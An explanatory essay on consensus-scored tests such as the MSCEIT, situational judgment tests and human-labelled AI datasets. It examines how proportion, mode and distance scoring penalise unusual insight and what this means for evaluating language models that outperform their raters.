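# What consensus-scored tests can measure once a model outperforms the raters

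## Tests whose answer key is human agreement

A consensus-scored test is a test whose answer key consists of the most common answers from a group of people. The key to an arithmetic test, by contrast, follows from the rules of arithmetic and doesn't depend on what people answer. Psychologists have used consensus scoring to measure emotional and social skill since the 1990s, and AI researchers build many of their datasets on the same principle. The method works tolerably well as long as the test taker is no better than the people who made the key. Above that level, a mistake and an unusually good answer can be impossible to tell apart, because both differ from what most people said.

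A rater is a person whose answers go into the key, or who grades what somebody else produces. The test-taker is the person or AI model that gets the score. A key made from raters' answers is a consensus key, and if the raters are specialists it is also an expert key. An expert key is still a vote, taken among specialists instead of the public, because nobody checks the answers against anything other than opinion.

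Tests are scored by consensus mostly because, for some skills, there is nowhere to look up the answers. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, imagine somebody writing a vocabulary test for American colonists before Noah Webster compiled his dictionary. No convenient reference book could settle what "hickory" meant. Professors at Oxford and Cambridge would have been poor judges of American usage, and a broad survey of colonists would probably have produced a better key. Legree and colleagues think that emotional and social knowledge is in much the same state. People plainly have it, some more than others, but nobody has properly written it down and there are no certified experts to ask.

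(The vocabulary case flatters the method a little. A word means whatever its speakers use it to mean, so a survey of speakers can hardly go wrong. A man in a photograph doesn't become sad because most onlookers think he is.)

Emotional problems also tend to have several decent answers. In *Feeling Smart*, a 2005 overview, Grewal and Salovey call the choice of correct answers the biggest problem in testing emotional ability, since there are dozens of ways to handle many emotional situations. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an employee who feels angry after getting negative feedback from a supervisor. Suppressing the anger is a good move if the employee wants to stay on good terms with the boss, but a worse one if the aim is to keep some self-esteem and feel less frustrated. A question that leaves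 out the goal has no single right answer, so test makers use a vote to choose one.

### Three families of test

The first family is the ability test of emotional intelligence. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced emotional intelligence to scientific psychology in 1990, defining it as the ability to monitor feelings in oneself and others, tell them apart, and use that information to guide thought and action. Many questionnaires ask people to rate their own emotional intelligence, which is about as uninformative as asking them to rate how smart they are. An ability test gives them problems to solve instead. The best known is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), published in 2002, which will serve as the running example. It has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each of four "branches" of the ability. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovery-Caruso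 Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)* (Brackett and Salovey, 2006) describes the branches as follows.

| Branch | Tasks | What the test-taker does |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Faces; Pictures | Rates how much of an emotion a photographed face expresses, or a landscape or abstract design suggests |
| Using emotions to help thinking | Sensations; Facilitation | Rates how far a feeling such as shame resembles "cold", "blue" or "sweet"; judges which moods help with which activities |
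| Understanding emotions | Blends; Changes | Picks the emotion that several others combine to form, or the one that is likely to come next |
| Managing emotions | Emotion management; Relationship management | Rates how effective various actions would be in handling one's own feelings or someone else's |

Grewal and Salovey give an example item in the style of the test. Tom feels anxious and a bit stressed about all the work he has to do, and then his supervisor brings him another project. The test-taker chooses whether he feels overwhelmed, depressed, ashamed, self-conscious or jittery. Most readers will say "overwhelmed", and the answer key comes from such responses. The test's developers gave the items to more than 5,000 people in several countries. Each answer earns credit according to the share of that sample who chose it, so an answer that 71% chose is worth 0.71 of a point.

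A second key uses the same arithmetic with different raters, 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotions. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared these researchers with 2,112 members of the public. The researchers endorsed many of the same answers and agreed with one another more than the public did, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as with emotions in faces. This is mildly reassuring, but the overlap alone is weak evidence that either group is right, because 21 ordinary people would also mostly agree with a large sample of the public.

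The second family, the situational judgment test, comes largely from workplace psychology, where its usual purpose is to predict how well people will do a job. Legree and colleagues describe the format: a scenario, a list of possible responses or interpretations, and a test-taker who has to evaluate them. The supervisor case makes a plausible item (this wording is invented):

> Your supervisor criticises your report in front of the team, and you think the criticism is unfair. Rate each response from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective).
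>
> (a) Say nothing and revise the report.
> (b) Ask for a private conversation later in the day.
> (c) Defend the report on the spot.
> (d) Complain to the supervisor's own manager.

To make the key, the developer typically has specialists, such as experienced managers, rate each response, and might then average their ratings. Test-takers do well by staying near those averages. If the managers gave (c) an average of 2.1, somebody who rates it 5 loses points, whatever their reason. Legree and colleagues propose that, where no experts are available, the test-takers' own average ratings can serve as the key. Each person's score then depends on how far their ratings are from the group's. The boundary between these two families is loose, since the MSCEIT's managing-emotions items are effectively situational judgment items.

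The third family consists of AI datasets that several people have labelled. These are collections of examples with answers attached, which developers use to train or test models. The answer is often a matter of judgment, such as whether the comment "Great, another meeting about meetings" (also invented) is sarcastic. If a developer pays five people to read the comment and four say yes, the developer records "sarcastic" as the answer, and a model that answers "sincere" is marked wrong. Many datasets keep only the winning label, so later users can't tell a unanimous vote from a three-to-two split.

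AI researchers usually call labels based on human agreement "ground truth", but they are less firm than the term suggests. Perusquía-Hernández, Ayabe-Kanamura and Suzuki (2019), in *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*, note that human coders watching video are still the most common source of labels for systems that recognise facial expressions. When they tried this method, their coders agreed fairly well on whether somebody had smiled, but less well on whether the smile was spontaneous.

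### The smile that fools most of the raters

Smiles are useful for studying how a vote can go wrong, because we can find out without a vote whether a smile was posed. Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues showed people pleasant videos to make them smile, and separately asked them to pose smiles, even while watching something slightly unpleasant. These people then labelled their own smiles as posed or spontaneous. Next, 73 lay volunteers judged 54 silent clips, half of them posed and half spontaneous. They correctly identified 57% of the posed smiles and 58% of the spontaneous ones, where guessing would average 50%. An algorithm that read the electrical activity of the facial muscles told the two kinds apart more than 90% of the time. So the difference was real, though the algorithm used signals that viewers don't have.

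Silent clips without context are a hard test, and other researchers have found people somewhat better at judging whether a smile is genuine. Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*, put the usual results between about 55% and 70%, with large differences between individuals. In the experiment behind *Susceptibility to emotional contagion for negative emotions improves detection of smile authenticity*, the average was 68% and individual scores ranged from 28% to 100%.

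Some of that spread must be luck, but Ruan and colleagues also found that people can learn the skill, which luck doesn't explain. Their student volunteers started at about 66%. One group was told to watch the timing of the mouth, because real smiles spread and fade more slowly, and rose to 78%. Another group was told to watch for crinkling around the eyes and did not improve. The clips therefore contain information that an observant person can use and that most people don't.

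(The eye crinkle is the sign that popular accounts of fake smiles usually mention, supposedly because nobody can produce it at will. The example is better off without it. Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, report no strong support for the idea that particular muscles give away a real emotion. The experiments in *The portrait of Dorian Gray* also point to the mouth, which widens faster and further in a posed smile.)

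Suppose a test-maker puts posed smiles into a consensus-scored test and asks whether each person is really happy. The raters do beat chance, so the majority will be right about some of the smiles, but it will be wrong about the convincing fakes. Say there are ten posed smiles, and 66% of raters see through the pose on seven of them but only 36% do on the other three. Average accuracy is then 57%, just as in the experiment. If the key takes the majority answer for each clip, a perfect observer scores seven out of ten, while someone fooled by exactly the three fakes that fool the majority scores ten.

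The posed smile is a problem for a consensus key only if the key is supposed to represent what the person feels. The MSCEIT's face items ask how much happiness a face *expresses*, and a posed smile arguably does express happiness, whatever the person feels. On that reading, the majority is right and the perfect observer has answered a different question.

The MSCEIT's developers at first favoured the public's vote, on the grounds that emotional expression evolved and people largely share it. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) recalls the objection that a general vote might fail to pick out the people who are especially good at understanding emotions. The developers therefore recommended the key made by the 21 researchers for the MSCEIT, and their revision, the MSCEIT 2, drops vote-counting altogether. An expert key solves the smile problem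 only if the experts are not fooled by the smiles that fool everybody else. Many of the 21 had spent their careers studying emotion, which is some reason to think they might do better, but studying expressions and reading them are different skills. Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues leave open whether specially trained coders would beat their lay volunteers.

### Picking an answer and writing one

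In all these examples, the test-taker picks from a list or a scale, and a program compares the choice with what the raters chose. The raters never see the test-taker's answer. In another common set-up, the test-taker writes something and the raters grade it.

IQ tests have long included questions scored by human agreement. *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2001) quotes the manual of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale on how its developers scored vocabulary and comprehension questions, which have many acceptable answers. Two team members independently sorted the responses into groups and resolved their disagreements. The team then gave each group 0, 1 or 2 points for quality. Mayer and colleagues were replying to critics who doubted that tests of emotional intelligence have correct answers, and they argued that ordinary intelligence tests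 also rely on expert agreement.

Graded written answers can reward unusual insight that a multiple-choice test would mark wrong, because a grader can recognise a good answer that they would never have come up with. Suppose a test-taker writes about a clip of a posed smile, "It came and went too quickly, I think he's just being polite." A grader who had taken the smile for real might watch the clip again and give full marks. On a multiple-choice test whose answer key lists the smile as real, the same insight would be marked wrong, and nobody would read the reason for it. But a grader may also watch the clip again, still see nothing, and mark the answer down, or may favour an answer because it is long, warm and confident, whether or not it is right.

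AI research uses both set-ups. A model that takes the MSCEIT is picking answers, while people who rate the empathy of a model's reply to somebody in distress are grading. Readers of a claim that a model "beat humans" at emotional or social skill need to know which set-up was used. In the picking case the model agreed with the raters more than other people did, and in the grading case the raters liked its work better.

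For a long time, ignoring all this did little harm. Human test-takers came from much the same population as the raters, and AI models were so much worse than the raters that nearly every disagreement with the key was the model's mistake. That stopped being a safe assumption between 2024 and 2026, when language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose) reached or passed the level of a typical person on many kinds of test. Researchers gave them emotional and social tests that psychologists had written for people, and claims that models had outscored humans soon followed. Many people had meanwhile started taking their personal troubles to chatbots, so the truth of those claims mattered outside the laboratory. Now, when a strong model disagrees with the key, either one may be wrong, and a list of popular answers doesn't help decide which.

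## Deciding what the agreed answer stands for

An evaluator has to decide how the raters' agreement relates to the right answer before asking whether a test-taker who disagrees with the key might be right. Agreement can make the answer true, as it does with the meaning of "hickory". It can also be evidence of a separate fact, as when most onlookers judge that a man in a photograph is sad. Or it can be a forecast, as when forty managers recommend a quiet word with an angry colleague because they expect it to go better than the alternatives. Many tests mix all three, so the evaluator has to decide item by item.

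### If every rater changed their mind

Agreement makes the answer true if the right answer would change when every rater changed their mind. If the right answer would stay the same, the raters were reporting or predicting something, and after changing their minds they would be getting it wrong. "Every rater" here includes everybody the raters stand for. If only the twenty people on the panel changed their minds about "hickory", they would just be mistaken about English. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a similar question about whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

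The answer to this question is "no" for both evidence and forecasts. They differ in whether the fact already exists when the raters vote. The man in the photograph had already felt something, which somebody could in principle have recorded, but what would cheer him up isn't settled until somebody tries.

Here are four invented items.

| Item | If every rater changed their mind | Role of agreement | How a test-taker could be better |
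|---|---|---|---|
| The invitation says seven o'clock. When is it polite to arrive? | The polite time would change | Makes the answer true | Know the customs more completely than any one rater |
| Is the man in this clip really pleased? | He would feel the same as before | Evidence | See through a smile that fools most raters |
| A colleague is panicking before a talk. What will calm her fastest? | The same things would calm her as before | Forecast | Pick what works when most people would pick something else |
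| You forgot a colleague's leaving party. Which message is the best apology? | Part of the answer would change | Makes the answer true, and forecast | Know what counts as an apology, and also what will work on this colleague |

The apology item fits two roles because a good message must both count as an apology and mend things with a particular colleague. The community decides what counts as an apology, so if everybody came to accept "I'm sorry you were upset" as a full apology, it would be one. But this colleague may hate formal apologies and prefer a joke. An evaluator can split the item by asking separately what most people would accept as an apology and which message she would respond to best.

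(Moral questions are harder to place, because philosophers disagree about whether any amount of agreement could make a moral answer true.)

The roles also determine what outscoring people can mean. Suppose each rater taking a quiz on 100 customs knows 90 of them, with the gaps in different places, so that the majority gets all 100 right. A test-taker who also gets 100 has beaten every rater and tied with the group. Nobody can do better than that, because a community as a whole can't be wrong about its own customs. A language model that had read enough etiquette columns could plausibly manage this on a test of social norms without knowing anything about manners that the public as a whole doesn't. The whole group can be wrong about the smile and the panicking colleague, so a test-taker can beat it there, but a consensus key counts every such win as an error.

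Philosophers have studied both ways in which people's attitudes can settle an answer, one of which is convention. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis analyses a convention as, roughly, a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, and that they prefer to keep to as long as others do. Driving on the right is a standard example, and driving on the left would have worked just as well. On this account a convention consists of what people do and expect, so a survey of opinions can misreport it. For example, raters might all say that the polite time to arrive is exactly seven, but all arrive at ten past.

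The other way is through reactions that nobody has to coordinate, such as finding a joke funny. Properties that depend on such reactions are called response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Colour is the usual example. On one account, for a tomato, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal light. How much happiness a face expresses, as distinct from what the person feels, is plausibly response-dependent too, and this is the most generous reading of the MSCEIT's face items. Even then, the actual raters can be wrong if they were tired or the photograph was too dark. Imagining that everybody's mind changed overnight also gives a less clear result here, since philosophers disagree about whether tomatoes would stop being red if everybody's eyes changed.

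Some philosophers also connect truth in general with agreement, but their theories give little support to scoring by survey. *An Investigation of Empirical Scoring Methods for Ability Measurement* (Jobmann, 2018) reviews several of them. For Jürgen Habermas, agreement indicates truth only when it results from a discussion in which everybody has the same chance to speak and give reasons. Raters who fill in questionnaires alone have had no such discussion. Nicholas Rescher concluded that consensus is at best supporting evidence for a claim.

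### The case for trusting the majority, and the case against

The people behind the MSCEIT have themselves moved from one role to another. Jobmann quotes a 1990 paper by Mayer and co-authors that speaks of "the ability to perceive emotions that were consensually viewed as present". On that definition agreement makes the answer true, and somebody who sees through a convincing fake smile has simply failed to show the ability. By 2001 Mayer and colleagues were defending a different claim, that emotional problems have correct answers and that the majority can generally find them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

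1. Emotional expressions evolved, so people everywhere read them in broadly the same way. Mayer and colleagues cite Darwin, and Paul Ekman's cross-cultural research on faces. On Ekman's view, cultures differ in their rules about when one may show a feeling.
2. Emotional knowledge is about people. Fear follows threat and anger follows a blocked goal because that is how people generally react, so it helps to know how most people would react.
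3. Experts on emotion learn by studying those reactions, and end up with a tidier version of what the public already thinks. Physicists are in a different position, because they can discover that the public is wrong about how heavy objects fall.
4. Experts and the public should therefore produce nearly the same key, and they do. When Mayer and colleagues scored over 2,000 people on the MSCEIT with both keys, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

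The evolutionary premise is a good reason to expect the majority to beat chance, but a poor reason to expect its mistakes to be random. A posed smile is useful because nearly everybody reads smiles the same way. A signal that everybody shares can therefore also produce a shared error, where most raters are wrong in the same direction.

The premise about typical reactions holds for people in general, but an item may be about one person. For example, Tom, whose supervisor has just brought him another project, could be pleased to be trusted with it.

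Mayer and colleagues themselves supply a possible counterexample to the idea that experts merely refine public opinion. The popular answer to why Billy beat up Bobby is that Billy was unhappy about himself, but research available in 2001 suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem. Mayer and colleagues play this down because findings in psychology are contentious and often reversed. That is a fair point and a reason to leave the item out of the test, but it doesn't make the popular answer right.

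Mayer and colleagues were replying to Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews (2001), who had given their own sample the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale, the MSCEIT's predecessor. Roberts and colleagues scored the test with both a public key and an expert key, and the two estimates of overall ability correlated at only 0.26. They concluded that one of the two methods had to be abandoned, and they doubted that the questions had objective answers. In the worst case, they wrote, as quoted by Jobmann, consensus scores might "simply indicate the extent of agreement with cultural or gender-based prejudices".

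The reply to the 0.26 correlation is mostly convincing. Two of the test's authors had made the expert key, and two people's quirks can easily distort a key. A simpler comparison of the same data gave 0.48. The worst disagreement was over perceiving emotions, where the correlation was 0.02. This counts somewhat against the evolutionary argument, which should work best for perception, but the disagreement largely disappeared on the newer test, which used 21 experts.

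Experts and the public could still share the same errors, and the 0.98 is an average over ordinary people and 141 items. The keys could differ on a few items without lowering that average much, and those might be the items on which an unusually perceptive test-taker would stand out.

The critics also charged that the test measures conformity. They thought the emotionally intelligent person is sometimes the nonconformist, such as a writer or artist who finds a new way to express an emotion. Mayer and colleagues answer by distinguishing convergent thinking, the capacity to find the correct answer, from conventional thinking, a limited outlook. They argue that a composer doesn't show creativity by consistently playing off key, and that a novelist who can't tell how readers will react to a character won't move them. On this view, the artist should do well on the test and then go further.

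This works for an artist who knows the usual reading and is willing to give it. A test-taker who knows the usual reading but thinks it is wrong about this face has to either give an answer they don't believe or lose points.

*Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), the critics' rejoinder, accepted that the scoring methods had come closer together. The critics still objected that the tests ignored group differences in what counts as normal social behaviour, and might confuse competence with learned skills and culture. The developers were still defending their scoring in *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), more than a decade before they dropped vote-counting from the revised test.

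### Recovering expert knowledge from people who aren't experts

Some of the best evidence for consensus keys comes from leadership and driving, where Legree and colleagues used the test-takers' own average ratings as the key, a method they proposed and call consensus based measurement. The idea is that people learn a field like leadership from their own experience, and each person has seen a different, incomplete set of cases. Their sound judgments should therefore overlap while their mistakes differ, so averaging removes much of the error. Together, a large group of moderately experienced people may even have seen more kinds of cases than a few experts have.

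The same reasoning explains why agreement can be a sign of knowledge. If two people know the truth imperfectly and err independently, the correlation between their answers is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. Two people whose answers each correlate 0.7 with the truth should correlate at about 0.49 with each other, and two people at 0.9 should correlate at about 0.81.

Legree and colleagues first tried this on a test for supervisors, with 198 possible actions across 49 scenarios. They hoped the test-takers' average ratings would correlate with the experts' at between 0.40 and 0.60. The correlation was 0.72, and they estimated that it would have been 0.95 without the random error in both sets of averages.

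The raters for a test of military leadership included 355 cadets at West Point, who had practically no army experience, and 50 lieutenant colonels with an average of 18 years' service. The cadets' average ratings correlated 0.96 with the colonels', and a cadet's score was almost the same whichever group supplied the key. Yet the colonels outscored even the top quarter of the cadets. So a key made by novices can be used to identify people who are better than the novices, provided that "better" means closer to what the novices believe on average.

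The weakest quarter of the cadets made a worse key. Their averages still correlated at 0.85 with the colonels', but were closer together. When the colonels' averages for two actions differed by one point, theirs differed by about 0.3 points.

All this is impressive evidence that amateurs can stand in for experts, but not that the experts are right about leadership. Cadets and colonels from the same army could easily share a mistaken idea of it. Legree and colleagues say that the errors cancel only "in the absence of systematic biases". They also mention clinical psychology, graduate admissions and economic forecasting as fields where experts may not do much better than novices.

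Legree and colleagues' driving research goes further by comparing consensus scores with crash records rather than opinions. Soldiers said how much a driver should slow down in 14 situations, such as snow with heavy traffic, or being upset about family finances. They were scored by how far their answers were from the group's average. Soldiers with better scores on this test and a companion test had slightly fewer crashes, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20. The items about the driver's own state, such as stress or a head cold, predicted crashes best.

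Those correlations are small, but crashes are hard to predict from any test of knowledge or ability. They show that a popular forecast can contain real information, but not that the average is the best answer. The average soldier thought a driver upset about money should slow down by about 8 miles per hour, and a soldier who said 15 lost points. Finding out which answer was right would require a closer look at the crash records.

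The most direct way to check a vote is to compare it with known correct answers. Jobmann took 18 items from an international mathematics test, with responses from 15,992 people, and the vote matched the correct key on every item. In simulations, consensus scoring also did well when the raters were able and the items easy. It did worse on hard items in an experiment by Barchard, Hensley and Anderson (2013), which Jobmann describes. They gave 353 people a vocabulary test and compared the vote with the dictionary. For words of easy or medium difficulty, the vote picked the dictionary's answer at least 90% of the time. For hard words it did so no more than about half the time, and even a key made by the best tenth of the test-takers matched the dictionary only 75% of the time. Testing a strong model requires hard items, for which the vote is least reliable.

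An answer about a word's meaning is true because the people who use the word agree on it. Presumably most of the 353 didn't know the hard words, and guessing at an unfamiliar word isn't using it. So a dictionary can be right about a hard word even when most of the 353 disagree with it.

### Whose agreement counts

The same problem comes up whenever groups judge an item differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a slang term that one group finds offensive and another finds funny. If both groups contribute raters, the larger one tends to decide the answer key.

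Barchard and Russell (2006), in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, worked out when consensus scoring is unfair to the smaller group. Suppose the scoring key for an item comes from the answers of 70 women and 30 men (these numbers are invented). 60% of the women choose A and 40% choose B, while 40% of the men choose A and 60% choose B. A wins by 54 votes to 46. Under mode scoring, where only the most popular answer earns credit, the women average 0.60 and the men 0.40. With a key made by men alone, the men would have averaged 0.60. Under proportion scoring, the MSCEIT's method, each answer earns the share of people who chose it, and the gap nearly disappears, at 0.51 against 0.49. Barchard and Russell therefore prefer proportion scoring, though it also favours the larger group when nearly everyone in one group chooses one answer and nearly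 everyone in the other chooses a different one.

Scoring each group against its own key would remove the gap, but Barchard and Russell point out that this assumes all groups are equally knowledgeable. Experts are a small group too, so it makes little sense to assume either that the minority is wrong or that everybody is equally right. It may also be illegal to use somebody's sex or ethnicity in scoring for hiring or admissions, and even a ten-item scale needs about 100 raters from every group. The proposal can't be applied to an AI model, because a model has no group of its own.

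How to handle a difference between groups depends on the role that agreement plays. If the item is about manners, each group can be right about its own customs, so the item should name the community and the key should come from its members. If the item is about what somebody felt, two conflicting answers can't both be right, and separate keys would hide the mistake by rewarding each group for its own reading. If the item asks for a forecast, such as what will best calm a colleague, the answer depends mostly on the colleague. It may differ between Naples and Osaka, so the raters need to know people like her, whoever is taking the test.

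Legree and colleagues suggest scoring the same answers against several groups' keys, which is probably the most useful option for AI models. This could show, for example, that a model's answers about good manners are close to those of young Americans but far from those of their grandparents, a difference that a single score would hide. The approach requires knowing how to separate the groups. Cultural consensus theory, a statistical method for pooling people's answers, can help identify them.

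If appointed experts set the agreed answer, it still depends on which experts are chosen. Brown, Grossenbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Can you crowdsource expertise?*, note that developers of situational judgment tests commonly use whichever experts are convenient, and that the definition of an expert is often ambiguous and inconsistent. If most of the experts come from one country or profession, they can outvote the rest, just as the women outvoted the men.

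Some AI researchers now have models vote instead of people. *Language Model Council* (2024) describes a case study in which every language model has an equal role in the verdict. The subject is emotional intelligence, chosen because human agreement on it is inherently low. If the question is about human manners, such a vote can't make an answer true, because the custom consists of people's habits and expectations, not the models'. The vote is at best evidence of what people think, and where people agree so little, there may be no single custom for the vote to reflect.

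## Checking how the scoring rule and the items treat unusual insight

After the raters vote, the test developer needs a rule for turning their votes into points. Depending on the rule, a test-taker who notices something most raters missed loses either all the credit for the item or only a little of it. The items matter at least as much as the scoring rule, because nobody can show unusual insight on a test made of easy questions.

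### Four scoring rules

The table below gives formulas for proportion, mode, distance and best/worst scoring. In distance scoring, the method from the supervisor item, test-takers lose points when their ratings differ from the managers' average. In best/worst scoring, which is common in situational judgment tests, the test-taker picks the best and the worst response to a situation, and the developer compares both choices with the key.

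| Rule | What the test-taker does | Score on one item |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Picks option *j* | *p(j)*, the share of raters who picked *j* |
| Mode | Picks option *j* | 1 if *j* is the raters' most popular option, otherwise 0 |
| Distance | Gives a rating *x* | The size of *x* − *k*, where *k* is the raters' average rating (lower is better) |
| Best/worst | Names a best and a worst response | +1 for each match with the key, −1 for calling the keyed worst the best, −1 for calling the keyed best the worst |

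Some developers square the distances, so that one large miss lowers the score more than several small ones. Others measure the distance from the most popular rating instead of the average. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) uses this method on a five-point scale, giving 1 point for the most popular rating and subtracting a quarter of a point for each step away from it.

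Suppose the item about the supervisor who criticises a report in front of the team uses best/worst scoring, and the key lists asking for a private conversation as the best response and complaining to the supervisor's own manager as the worst. A test-taker who agrees on both gets +2, one who reverses them gets −2, and blind guessing averages 0. Someone who notices a hint that this supervisor respects people who argue back might name defending the report on the spot as the best response. If they agree with the key about the worst, they get +1. If the hint had instead led them to name complaining to the manager as the best response, they would have scored −1 or −2, depending on which response they named as the worst. So an unusual answer loses more points if the raters judged it the worst response than if they chose it as neither best nor worst.

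### One item scored four ways

Suppose raters look at a photograph and rate how much sadness the face shows, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). Of these raters, 10% choose 1, 20% choose 2, 20% choose 3, 40% choose 4 and 10% choose 5. The average rating is 3.2.

| Answer | Share of raters | Proportion score | Mode score | Distance from the average (lower is better) | Closeness to the most popular rating |
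|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| Typical rater, on average | | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The typical rater's 0.26 under proportion scoring is the sum of the squared shares. A random member of the same population has a 10% chance of answering 1 and scoring 0.10, a 20% chance of answering 2 and scoring 0.20, and so on, which adds up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01. A test-taker who always picks the most popular answer gets 0.40. If the woman in the photograph was close to tears and hiding it well, the right answer was 5, and the one person in ten who saw this gets 0.10.

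The highest possible score on this item is 0.40. Under proportion scoring, the most popular answer to any item earns the most, so a test-taker who always chooses it gets the highest possible score. That test-taker also outscores the typical rater whenever some answers are more popular than others and the raters aren't unanimous.

Suppose a test has 100 items with the same split of votes. The most popular answer is right on 90 of them, and on the other ten the right answer is one that 10% of raters chose. A perfect observer, who gets every item right, scores 90 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.10 = 37. That is well above the typical rater's 26 but below the 40 scored by the steady conformist, who has only learned what people usually say. If the most popular answer were wrong on half the items, the perfect observer would score 25, slightly below the typical rater.

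A total of 37 could also come from a test-taker who tried to choose the most popular answer every time but slipped on ten items. A language model could plausibly be such a test-taker, since it learned from an enormous amount of human writing and doesn't get tired or bored. An evaluator who uses proportion scoring should therefore calculate the score for always choosing the most popular answer and report it next to the model's. The evaluator should also read the items on which the model departed from the popular answer, since slips and insight can produce the same total.

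The same weakness is more pronounced in mode scoring. On the 100 items, the conformist scores 100, the perfect observer 90 and the typical rater 40.

Under distance scoring, the safest answer to the item in the table is 3, although only a fifth of the raters chose it. The average falls there, between the people who saw a lot of sadness and the people who saw little. How much an unusual insight lowers a score depends on its direction. If the developer measures distance from the most popular rating, a test-taker who correctly answers 5 is one step away and does as well as the typical rater. If the correct answer were 1, perhaps because the woman was an actress between takes, the one rater in ten who saw this would get the worst possible score. Proportion scoring treats those two people identically because it ignores the order of the options.

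### What researchers have found about the rules

The comparison of scoring methods that developers of emotional intelligence tests cite most often used only 102 people's answers to two MSCEIT tasks, one about faces and one about abstract designs. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests* (2004), MacCann, Roberts and colleagues scored these answers in five ways: proportion, mode, distance, a lenient version of mode and an adjusted version of distance. They compared reliability (how consistently the items rank people), how well the scores spread people out, and validity. Proportion and mode scoring looked the most promising. According to Barchard and Russell, only these two gave scores that measured a single thing and related to other tests as they should.

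Goos and colleagues got a different result when they scored 56 medical students against the answers of 16 surgeons. The students read short cases of abdominal pain and judged how a new piece of information, such as the patient starting to vomit, changed the likelihood of a diagnosis. Scoring by distance from the surgeons' average had the highest reliability, at 0.79. Proportion scoring, adjusted so that the top answer always earned 1, had a reliability of 0.75, and mode scoring had the lowest, at 0.68.

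It would be a mistake to use either result to choose a rule for testing a strong model. Reliability is about consistency, and a test can measure people's knowledge of popular opinion very consistently. The rules do tend to agree about ordinary people, and the correlations between the students' scores under different rules ran from 0.81 to 0.99. But the rules could disagree about a test-taker who regularly sees what others miss, and a sample of 56 students may not include one.

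MacCann and colleagues also tried the method of reciprocal averages, which could in principle help a person with unusual insight. It gives each option a weight based on the average total score of the people who chose it, recalculates everyone's total with the new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing. A rare answer can gain value this way if the few people who choose it do well on the rest of the test. MacCann and colleagues found that the method reduced some weaknesses of proportion and mode scoring. But it still works only if most of the test is sound, because the first round of totals comes from ordinary consensus scoring.

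### Why small groups lose under mode scoring

In the earlier example with 70 women and 30 men, the men lost out because they preferred a different answer. Barchard and Russell prove that under mode scoring this is more than a quirk of those numbers. The proof is short:

1. Under mode scoring, a group's average on an item is the share of its members who chose the keyed answer.
2. That share is as high as it can be when the keyed answer is the group's own favourite.
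3. When two groups' votes go into one key, the larger group's favourite usually wins.
4. If both groups have the same favourite, the smaller group scores the same as it would with its own key. If they have different favourites, it usually scores lower. It can never score higher.

The smaller group can lose on an item but can't gain on one, so its losses don't cancel out over a long test. The larger group almost entirely determines the key, so it mostly scores as if it had written the key by itself.

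With proportion scoring, by contrast, a group can score higher with another group's key than with its own. In one of Barchard and Russell's examples, half of group A choose the first option, a quarter the second, and an eighth each the third and fourth. Group A averages 0.34 with its own key. Group B splits evenly between the first two options, and group A averages 0.375 with group B's key, because its second most common answer is worth more and few of its members chose the answers that lost value. Even when 60% of group B prefer the second option, so that the groups have different favourites, group A still does slightly better with group B's key (0.35) than with its own. A group can gain or lose from another group's key, so proportion scoring has no built-in bias against the smaller group.

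The exception is two groups that each agree strongly among themselves but disagree with each other. Barchard and Russell think this is unlikely on most ability tests and more likely in questions about values or beliefs. That is reasonable for men and women, or for ethnic groups, but a hard item with a real answer tends to produce this kind of split, because the people who know the answer agree with one another. Suppose 10% of the raters can see through a convincing fake smile and 90% can't. If each group is unanimous, the perceptive raters earn 0.10 on that item and everybody else earns 0.90. Although proportion scoring is fairer than mode scoring to a minority with different tastes, that advantage doesn't extend to a minority with the right answer.

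### Habits in using a rating scale

A test-taker can also lose points for reasons that have nothing to do with insight. Some people rate everything high, some stay near the middle, and some favor 1s and 5s. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2014), in *Profile Similarity Metrics as an Alternate Framework to Score Rating-Based Tests*, divide a person's ratings into three parts. Shape is the pattern of which responses the person rates above others, elevation is how high the ratings are overall, and scatter is how much of the scale the person uses. They argue that the score should depend on shape. Under distance scoring, people whose elevation or scatter differs from the key's can get low scores even when they rank the responses in almost the right order.

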